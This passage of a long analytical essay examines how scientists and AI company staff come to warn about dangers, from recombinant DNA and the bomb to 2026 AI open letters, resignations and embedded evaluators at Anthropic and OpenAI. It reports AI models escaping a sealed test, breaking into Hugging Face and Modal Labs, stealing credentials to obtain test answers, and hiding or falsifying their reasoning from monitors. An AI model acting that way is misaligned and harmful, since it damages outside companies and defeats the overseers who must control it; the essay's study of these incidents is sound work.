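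Tenure may also make academics more outspoken without making them more likely to warn, because it protects those who think a danger is exaggerated as well as those who fear it. In the 1976 dispute over Harvard's laboratory, some professors criticised the plan while others campaigned against restrictions on the research.

### Junior people who raise concerns and senior people who publish them

In the recombinant DNA case, the people who first voiced a concern were mostly junior to those who made it public, as Robert Pollack was to Paul Berg. Similarly, Eugene Rabinowitch wrote most of the Franck Report, which is named after a Nobel laureate, and Leo Szilard drafted the 1939 letter for Einstein.

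Such a relay lets each person do the part that is least risky for them. Junior scientists often do the practical work and hear about other people's experiments, which helps them notice hazards, and they can fairly safely mention a worry to a colleague. A public letter from a student would be riskier and might attract no attention. Senior scientists may be further from the bench, but they can get a letter into *Science* or a report to a cabinet secretary.

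This pattern, in which junior staff spot problems and professors publish them, could arise even if the two groups did not differ in courage or judgement. Junior staff greatly outnumber professors, so one of them would usually be the first to spot a problem even if every individual were equally likely to spot it. If journal editors listen mainly to professors, a professor will then usually be the one who publishes.

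Memory also distorts the record. Historians asked Pollack and Mertz what had happened in 1971 because Berg's later letter became famous. If a student elsewhere raised a similar worry and the professor dismissed it, no letter followed and nobody went looking for the student. Short accounts that mention only Berg also leave out the junior people, so the record may understate how many concerns begin with them.

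Not all the known cases fit the pattern. Niels Bohr, one of the most eminent physicists alive, took his concerns about the bomb directly to Roosevelt. Sherwood Rowland and his junior colleague Mario Molina published their warning about CFCs together. Mertz, the most junior person in Berg's story, needed Pollack to point out the hazard. Several of the scientists who received Andrew Lewis's hybrid viruses ignored the precautions he had sought.

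Surveys don't settle the question. A relay may start with a remark to a colleague, so Stansbury and Victor's finding that young newcomers seldom report to an authority doesn't necessarily contradict the pattern. The analysis of the federal employee survey left out 601 people, who would have included anyone who made such a remark and did nothing more. A better test would record worries as they came up in a random sample of laboratories and follow what happened to each one. Until someone does this, the relay is a plausible account of a few well-documented cases, most of them from two episodes.

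### Why more witnesses may not mean more warnings

A relay can also fail because each person assumes that someone else will speak. In 1985 the sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game called the volunteer's dilemma, which shows how this can happen even when everyone wants a warning. Suppose *n* people know about a danger. If at least one speaks, each of them gains a benefit *b*. Anyone who speaks loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. If nobody speaks, nobody gains anything.

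Each person would most like someone else to speak, but would rather speak than have everyone stay silent. Assume that they decide at the same time, without consulting one another, and that each stays silent with the same probability *s*. In equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing their behaviour, so speaking and silence must be equally attractive.

- Speaking is worth *b* − *c*, whatever the others do.
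- Silence is worth *b* unless all the others are silent too. The chance of that is *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup>, so silence is worth *b*(1 − *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup>) on average.

Setting these equal gives *s*<sup>*n*−1</sup> = *c*/*b*. The chance that all *n* people stay silent is *s*<sup>*n*</sup>, which equals (*c*/*b*)<sup>*n*/(*n*−1)</sup>. If a person who speaks loses a quarter of what each person gains from a warning, the results are as follows.

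| People who know | Chance that a given person speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |
| 100 | 1.4% | 25% |

A person who knows that nobody else has noticed always speaks, because the benefit exceeds the cost. As the group grows, each member relies more on the others, and the chance that nobody speaks rises towards *c*/*b*, or 25%. Adding witnesses makes a warning slightly less likely, and most of the drop comes from the first few.

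The model assumes that everyone knows about the danger and how many others know, that they all have the same amount to lose and gain, and that one warning is enough. In reality, people can wait to see whether anyone else speaks, or talk it over first. A lone first warning may also fail, and a second person's support is then valuable. Additional witnesses can help in ways the model excludes, for instance if one of them cares far more than the rest.

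The answer is stranger when people stand to lose different amounts by speaking. Suppose that the personal harm from speaking is a tenth of the benefit for a professor and half of it for a student. In the equilibrium where both choose at random, each must stay silent just often enough that the other has no reason to prefer speaking or silence. The professor therefore stays silent half the time, but the student only a tenth of the time. This is a poor explanation for brave students, because real people don't choose their odds so precisely. There are two other equilibria, in which either the professor or the student always speaks and the other relies on them to do so. Which of these happens depends on what they expect of each other, and this may be why people who see reporting as their own responsibility do more of it.

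The dilemma can't by itself explain the data on corporate fraud, in which employees exposed only 17% of the cases that management did not disclose. If ten employees knew about each fraud, the model would predict that much silence only if each employee's loss from speaking were about 85% of what exposure was worth to them. When employees have that much to lose, or so little interest in the result, the hope that someone else will act hardly matters.

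### Sharing the cost through joint letters

People who can talk to one another can also speak out together. De Maria, in *Whistleblowers and Organizational Protesters*, contrasts whistleblowing, which he treats as a solitary act, with protest, which mobilises a group. A joint letter is somewhere in between. An employer can dismiss one critic fairly easily but may not be able to replace fifty at once, and it is harder to portray fifty people as merely having a grudge.

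A joint letter can also produce a warning that nobody would give alone. Suppose a warning would benefit each of ten people by *b*, but anyone who gave it alone would lose 3*b*, so everyone keeps quiet. The ten then agree to publish a letter only if all of them sign, and the loss is divided evenly. Each signer now loses 0.3*b* and gains *b*, and nobody can leave the signing to others, because one refusal stops the letter. If nine signatures are enough, the tenth person can hope to benefit without signing, and the original dilemma partly returns.

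If a statement requires every signer's agreement, the most cautious signer can insist on weaker wording. Szilard softened his petition to attract more support even without such a requirement. A long list of names can also suggest more agreement than there is, as Stanley Cohen's signature did on the 1974 letter about recombinant DNA.

People who sign a warning together rarely share the risk equally. Junior scientists, like some of those who signed Szilard's petition in Chicago, might gain some protection from eminent names beside their own. But someone has to write the first draft and ask for signatures before anyone else has committed. Szilard did that in July 1945, and he was the one General Groves sought evidence against.

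## Who has warned about AI, and in what order

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies published a joint letter warning that AI development might speed up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Leo Szilard collected about 150 signatures for his 1945 petition on the atomic bomb, a danger that was secret from almost everyone but the people he asked to sign. The AI employees, by contrast, were warning of a danger that Alan Turing had described on the radio 75 years earlier.

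### Warnings about machines that did not exist

Turing's warning was public from the start, because he gave his talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes his prediction that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments. He still thought the "new danger" was a reason for anxiety.

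Turing is hard to classify. He was programming one of the world's first computers, so he was a project insider if the technology in question is the computer. If the technology is a thinking machine, he was at most a field insider, because nobody had built one.

Norbert Wiener, a professor of mathematics at MIT, examined in more detail how control might fail in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* (Wiener, 1960). He described programs that learned to play draughts from the record of earlier games. After 10 to 20 hours of play, they could beat the people who had programmed them. He argued that the designer of such a machine loses track of how it reaches its conclusions, and may work this out only long after it has acted. He compared the designer to a driver whose car may hit a wall before he can react to what he sees.

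Wiener also saw that a machine could do harm by pursuing exactly the goal people gave it. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner with unsold bottles before he learned he should have stopped production six months earlier. A machine that had learned from war games might win on points at the cost of national survival.

Wiener was an insider in the field. He relied on people who had played against the draughts programs, and he left predictions about chess to friends who were working on it. In their early technical warnings, both he and Turing referred to Samuel Butler, an outsider who had come before them.

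Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known draughts program, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* four months later, arguing that a machine has no will and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. Samuel was the person closest to the machine and the least worried, as Robert Pollack's remarks about recombinant DNA would lead one to expect. But he was right about his own program, and Wiener was mainly worried about its successors.

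Irving John Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, added the idea that now worries many people at AI companies. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a still better one. Muehlhauser traces the idea to 1959, but Good's best-known paper on it appeared in 1965, when he held research posts at Trinity College, Oxford, and the Atlas Computer Laboratory, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*.

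People often quote Good's paper as a warning, and it partly was. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention anyone needed to make. Gizmodo points out that most people leave out his condition, that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out the opening sentence, in which Good said that human survival depended on building the machine early. In 1998 he wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction".

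### From philosophers to company founders

The next people to press the argument mostly worked outside university computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as soon as possible. He soon decided that such a system would be dangerous unless someone first worked out how to make it safe, and he has warned about it ever since. In 2003 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. The example resembles Wiener's bottle factory, except that the machine is too capable for its owner to switch off. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to a much larger audience.

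Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, began warning the public at about the same time. In a 2014 article, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be the worst mistake in history. Wilczek had reassured readers about the Brookhaven collider 15 years earlier.

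By then, some of the people starting AI companies agreed. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he recommended Bostrom's book.

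People from all these groups signed the open letters of 2023, but they did not all sign the same ones. In March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* notes that Russell and Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, supported the call, but that Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement asked for no restrictions, so signing it committed them to much less than supporting the pause would have.

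Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google that same month so he could speak freely. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Hinton had believed general AI was decades away but now expected it sooner. Hinton put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%.

| Date | Who warned | Relation to the work |
|---|---|---|
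| 1951 | Turing | Project insider on computers, field insider on thinking machines |
| 1960 | Wiener | Field insider |
| 1965 | Good, with an argument for building the machine | Field insider |
| 2000s | Yudkowsky | Between field insider and outsider; he had hoped to build it |
| 2003 and 2014 | Bostrom | Outsider |
| 2011 | Legg of DeepMind | Project insider |
| 2014 | Russell, with three physicists | Field insider, with outsiders |
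| March 2023 | Signers of the pause letter | Mostly field insiders and outsiders |
| May 2023 | Hinton | Project insider who had just left |
| May 2023 | Signers of the extinction statement | All three |
| June 2024 | Signers of the "right to warn" letter | Mostly project insiders |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Project insiders, speaking as a company |
| July 2026 | Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* | Project insiders |

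### What company staff can be first to know

Theorists and academics were the first to warn of the general danger, but this is little evidence of whether company staff were willing to speak. DeepMind, the oldest of the three best-known frontier AI companies, was founded in 2010, 59 years after Turing's talk. Before then, there were hardly any company staff who could have given a warning, as was also true of gene splicing in 1973.

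People also don't need inside information to assess the general argument that a machine more capable than people, pursuing a goal that differs from theirs, may be impossible to correct. Those who assessed it without such information had decades to publish it, so an employee who makes the same argument today may persuade more people but won't be the first to make it.

Employees can still be the first to report facts about particular systems, such as what a model did in a test, how much of the company's research it now does, or which precautions the company skipped. Outsiders may have no way to learn these things until someone inside tells them. Academics can partly judge how soon the danger will arrive by following published results, but staff see the next model months before the public does. Hinton was giving evidence about timing when he said he had shortened his forecast, though the danger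 he warned of was not new.

Anthropic's June 2026 essay, *When AI builds itself*, centered on a worry that I. J. Good had already raised, that AI systems might build their own successors and slip out of human control. The new information was that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its own software, and that engineers were producing about eight times as much code per quarter as they had from 2021 to 2025. Nobody outside the company could have measured either figure. But the company chose to publish them, so the disclosure is closer to management reporting a fraud than to employees exposing one.

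### Two resignations in February 2026

Two researchers who left AI companies in the same week in February 2026 received wide coverage as insiders warning of danger, though their complaints had little in common.

Mrinank Sharma had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, which worked on problems such as AI-assisted bioterrorism. *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) reproduces the letter Sharma wrote to colleagues and then posted publicly. He said that the world was in peril, not only from AI or bioweapons but from "a whole series of interconnected crises". He wrote that he had seen, at Anthropic and elsewhere, how hard it was to act on one's values, and described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", but gave no example of it. He also said he hoped to take a degree in poetry. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work but that he had not been its head of safety or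 in charge of its wider safeguards.

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI after two years because it had started testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a *New York Times* essay, which DT Next reprinted, she argued that users had confided their medical fears and religious beliefs because they thought the chatbot had no hidden agenda. She warned that advertising based on what they had confided could manipulate people in ways nobody yet understood. She did not object to advertising itself and expected the first advertisements to follow OpenAI's rules, but she feared that the company would eventually break those rules for money, as she thought Facebook had. Her proposed remedies included an independent board with binding power over the use of conversations and a trust that would control users' data on their behalf.

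Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented 'Archive of Human Candor' Is Dangerous* preferred Hitzig's warning because it was about something real and imminent, and it was certainly easier to act on. But neither she nor Sharma told the public much that only an insider could know. OpenAI had already announced the advertisements, and Hitzig cited press reports for her claim that the company was trying to increase its number of daily users. She had unusual standing to make her argument, but she based it on public facts. Sharma may have had evidence, but he didn't share it publicly.

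Neither warning was the first, and Hitzig's was not about loss of control, so only the other resignation counts as evidence that insiders fear losing control of AI. CNN also reported that two co-founders of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left within 24 hours of each other that week without a clear public reason. In Hirschman's terms, they chose exit but, as far as the public could tell, not voice.

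Sharma's letter had about a million views in two days, while the post in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic that September had more than 100 million. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing. Polls showed that the American public turned against new data centres in February and March, so people were readier to hear bad news about AI by September. He also points out that beliefs, true or false, can keep spreading because people keep encountering them. The size of a warning's audience therefore doesn't show how good the warning is.

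### A break-in that the victim reported first

In July 2026 the public first heard what an AI system had done from an outside company, and learned whose system it was from the developer.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, announced on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) describes how the agent planted a malicious dataset, gave itself wider access and stole credentials. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 of the agent's actions but could not identify the model behind it.

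Five days later OpenAI said that the models were its own. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they included the recently released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. OpenAI had weakened their safeguards to test how well they could find and exploit flaws in software. The models were supposed to work inside a sealed environment, but they found a previously unknown flaw in it, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that they also broke into Modal Labs, another technology company.

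As with PFOS, outsiders detected something that only the company behind it could identify. Unlike 3M, OpenAI came forward within a week, but it seems to have noticed the intrusion later than Hugging Face, the company harmed. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own test. Project insiders have the best view of what a system does in the laboratory, but once it gets out, the people it harms may be the first to notice what it is doing.

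### Pacing the Frontier

The joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), came a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to control the results. It adds that society may need to buy time, but that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Its only request is that the US government support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

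They had not yet asked anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it, but did not want to pause.

The break-in at Hugging Face probably helped the letter attract signatures. One signer from OpenAI wrote that recent events had shown a need to spend more on alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. But the letter does not mention the break-in, and its main concern is the one Anthropic had raised seven weeks earlier. When Anthropic endorsed the letter, it cited its own June research rather than OpenAI's accident.

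The number of signers grew from 1,134 on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) to 1,224 the day after (the blogger thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 2026) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

Many signers were in charge of the work that worried them. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, a smaller AI company. Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Google's vice-president for AI safety and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs his own company, also signed. The 20 names at the top of the letter's website did not include the chief executives of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. However, OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and Altman told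 reporters that the company had helped shape the wording.

The letter is therefore a poor test of whether employees will speak against their employers. In the recombinant DNA case, junior people raised a concern and senior people published it. Here senior people signed at the top, so any junior employee who followed was agreeing with management. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, gave their employer but not their name. Some may have signed before they knew their company approved, and others may have disliked publicity or feared the company would change its mind.

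*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list posted by a programmer using the name akrolsmir (2026), shows where the signers worked. The last column uses estimates by the researcher Andrew Trask, quoted by thezvi and based on slightly later counts.

| Employer | Signers on 28 July | Share of all signers | Estimated share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
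| Google | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | Not estimated |
| Others | 18 | 2% | Not estimated |

These percentages are rough. Trask took staff numbers from LinkedIn, and for Google he compared signers from the whole company with the staff of Google DeepMind alone, which overstates the share. At least one Google signer worked on media customers for its cloud business. More than nine in ten employees at each of these three companies had not signed by that evening, but they had only had a day, so this does not mean they disagreed. The blogger thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing.

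Job titles give limited information about the signers, because many have the title "member of technical staff". The signers include many safety researchers, but also people who train models, recruiters, sales staff and a lawyer. All count as project insiders because they work in the organisation, but a recruiter at Anthropic may know little more about how its models behave than a well-read outsider.

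The signers also had different views on slowing down. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that humanity must slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one. Another colleague opposed stopping.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's organisation, thought the letter was still too soft. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or an overwhelming chance of collapse, the authorities would close it, and nobody would begin a joint statement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also thought readers could take "emerging risks" to mean either today's security failures or the end of humanity. The blogger thezvi agreed that the wording was vague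 but thought this was necessary to get so many important signatures, a compromise Szilard had also made. The number of signatures shows wide support for being able to slow down, but not how many signers expect a catastrophe.

### Companies that hire worried people

One explanation for all these warnings is that several AI companies were started by people who already feared the technology, and they attracted others who felt the same way. This has no close parallel in the history of the bomb or of gene splicing. Altman and Legg had stated their fears before their companies had much to sell. Amodei co-wrote a well-known 2016 paper on accidents in AI systems, and he left OpenAI with several colleagues to found Anthropic in 2021 as a company that would put safety first.

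Employees often say that they chose their work out of concern about AI's risks. Sharma wrote that he moved to San Francisco after his doctorate to contribute to AI safety. Hitzig joined OpenAI believing that she could help it get ahead of the problems it would create. A Google DeepMind signer of the July letter said that he had devoted his career to safety because he thought highly capable AI could go very badly.

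Recruitment of this kind could produce many worried employees even if nobody learned anything alarming at work. Suppose, with invented figures, that one in ten qualified people is very worried about AI, and that worried people are five times as likely as the rest to join a company that promises to be careful. Then 36% of its staff will be very worried on their first day. An outsider who compared the staff with the rest of the profession might conclude that they were worried because of what they had learned at work.

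This might explain why Anthropic's employees signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's and five times the rate of Google's. But Anthropic's chief executive had also signed, which made it safer for his staff to sign and perhaps a little awkward not to. The figures don't show how much each influence mattered.

Recruitment also can't explain people whose views changed on the job. Matthew Rahtz, who had spent three years evaluating AI systems at Google, said the recent pace of progress had shocked even him. Geoff Penington of OpenAI wrote that he used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder to find. Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades before he became publicly alarmed. Knowing what each signer believed on joining would be more informative, but nobody seems to have collected that information.

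If recruitment matters, it affects the step between noticing a hazard and speaking about it. Researchers in Berg's laboratory heard about the danger from somebody else. Many AI employees arrive already looking for danger, so they are less likely to miss a sign of it. They may also see it in an ambiguous result that a less worried person would dismiss.

### Whether the warnings are marketing

The opposite explanation is that companies warn about AI because the warnings make them money. A product that might end the world sounds powerful, which may attract investors. CNN said in February 2026 that AI executives have a financial incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do.

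The accusation sharpened in June. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging the whole industry to be ready to pause just as it prepared to sell shares to the public at a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed for the sale only days before. A columnist in the Miami Herald wrote that its safety message and its growth "run on the same calendar", and Tom's Hardware asked how much of the essay was bluster. By contrast, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations called the essay arguably the most important development in a month when the company was also fighting with the US government.

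The timing is suggestive, but Anthropic had been publishing warnings frequently for years, so some were likely to fall near a share sale. The founders' fears also predate the products. An essay from 2015 can't have been an advertisement for ChatGPT, although it may have helped Altman recruit people and raise money for OpenAI.

A better reply is that warnings have hurt the companies. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that this prompted the US government to act as a gatekeeper for new models. In June, about a week after the essay on self-improving AI, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two newest models, and the company suspended both for several weeks. A firm that only wanted to look impressive would have been unwise to keep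 telling the government how dangerous its products were. But Anthropic may not have foreseen the order when it published, so the harm it suffered is weaker evidence about its motives than if it had knowingly accepted that harm.

A profit motive makes a warning weaker evidence of sincerity, but it is still evidence. Suppose a worried company would publish such an essay 80% of the time, and an unworried one would do so 40% of the time for the attention. A reader who initially thought the company was equally likely to be worried or unworried should then be 67% confident that it is worried. If an unworried company had nothing to gain and would publish only 5% of the time, the reader should be 94% confident. A sincere company can still be wrong about the danger, as the recombinant DNA scientists were.

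Critics also suspect that companies want rules that would benefit them. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of using fear to lobby for regulation that would keep a few companies in control of AI. Meta gave its models away and stood to lose from such rules, so LeCun's argument also served his employer's interests.

*Pacing the Frontier* is open to this suspicion, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would tend to preserve the leaders' position, though it would also limit them the most. Two other statements from that July give a better idea of the companies' commercial interests. Willison describes a letter of 24 July, organised by Microsoft and signed by 235 companies, which defended models whose files anyone can download. It also defended distillation, in which developers train one model on the output of another.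 Anthropic did not sign it. Three days later, Anthropic said that it had never favoured banning downloadable models but wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, which would protect its own models from imitation. OpenAI eventually signed the Microsoft letter and also endorsed *Pacing the Frontier*. The companies that warn about AI evidently do not all want the same rules, and the details of their proposals show their interests more clearly than their warnings do.

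The accusation that warnings about AI are marketing is strongest against statements by companies and their executives. It is weaker against ordinary employees, many of whom own shares but can do little to affect their price. It is also weaker against Hinton, Russell and Bengio, and against Turing and Wiener, who had nothing to sell.

### What researchers in general believe

Surveys offer a partial check, because they also reach researchers who have never signed a public statement. In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The typical answer was 5% in most versions. Serious concern was therefore common across the field three years before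 *Pacing the Frontier*. However, only about 15% of the researchers invited took part, and those with strong views may have been more willing to reply.

Academics trust AI companies less than company researchers do. In a 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts in the United States, 60% of those at universities had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. Pollack would have expected company researchers to be more trusting, since their own work was in question. But experts who distrust the companies are also less likely to take jobs there. The survey question was about the companies' conduct, so the gap does not show that academics think a catastrophe more likely.

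## What AI company staff know and what it costs them to speak

University researchers who distrust AI companies can't see most of what those companies do. By late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each had models far stronger than any they had released, and only employees could give the first warning about many of those models' dangers. The companies wrote the contracts and share plans that largely determined what an employee stood to lose by giving one.

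### Models that stay inside the company

The public knew about two unreleased models in 2026 because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to mention them. In August, Anthropic disclosed a model it called Model 2. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it does not intend to release. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 28 August OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

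Outsiders can't find every risk by testing a finished model. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that no test of a final version could have caught the behaviour behind the July Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends on how a company monitors its models and what it does when one misbehaves, which nobody can learn from the model alone. Apollo Research was asking for more access, so it had an interest in this conclusion, but the break-in supports it.

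In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, 24 November), Mills (2026) reported that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. Some of her sources thought these problems could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

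OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company denies that staff are worried.

It is harder to say how many are. The signature counts and staff estimates for the July letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, imply that the two companies together employ about 15,000 people. Mills's two dozen sources equal less than 0.2% of that number, and some worked elsewhere. The sources also described their colleagues' opinions, so "many" may be accurate, but nobody has polled the staff.

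These employees gave the public information that no outsider had. Speaking through a reporter who withholds their names is also probably the least risky way for employees to warn the public. But readers can't check what the models did, or ask how close each source was to the tests.

### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Since October 2026, a few people outside the companies have also been able to see inside information. Most belong to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, or to similar organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. The company said it could not make all the relevant information public because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted evaluators to see the information and share their evidence and conclusions.

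METR had worked inside AI companies before, for shorter periods. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR also lists two exercises in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking a company's system for monitoring its own AI agents. The report on Anthropic's system was published in March and the one on OpenAI's in October. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Secrecy can evidently prevent a company from noticing its own problems, as well as prevent the public from hearing about them.

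OpenAI followed with narrower arrangements. Sam Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have employee-like access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a non-profit that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that analyses their internal workings). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published by Transluce, states that Transluce's access "is not comparable" to an employee's. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) set out the other three organisations' terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He was pleased that the programme existed but concluded that it did not meet Altman's promise.

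| Evaluator | Where | What it can see | Limits on what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, six people | Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as an employee would | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can require some redactions |
| METR | OpenAI | Records and test versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |
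| Apollo Research, six people for four months | OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and approved staff | OpenAI may request redactions; what staff say needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent evidence |
| Transluce, for six weeks from early December | OpenAI | A few models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests | Nothing about internal-only models; OpenAI may request other redactions |
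| Goodfire | OpenAI | The internal workings of models in training | Will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The rules about assessors talking to staff matter most for warnings. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, as saying that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo Research, Apollo must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. A worried engineer can therefore reach an outside expert in the same building, but not privately. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other staff and that it expected to deepen the arrangements over time.

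Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain the limits of Apollo's work publicly as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affects the conclusions. Transluce can also say whether redactions mattered, and will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Readers may therefore learn that something is missing but not whether it is alarming.

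Embedded evaluators are best described as field insiders with some of a project insider's access. They work in the organisation but not for it, and Anthropic's conditions rule out owning shares in the company they evaluate. Their position is close to that of Robert Pollack, who in 1971 knew what Paul Berg's laboratory planned and had no stake in the experiment. Unlike Pollack, who could tell anyone he liked, evaluators have agreed in advance to limits on what they reveal.

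Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. He wrote in September, and Anthropic has since given up its veto over the embedded team's reports, which answers part of his criticism. The social ties remain a problem, and access alone does not guarantee a warning, since auditors see a company's books but are seldom the first to expose its frauds.

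### How long the public still has to wait

METR's reviews of Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 show how much evaluators can tell the public under different terms.

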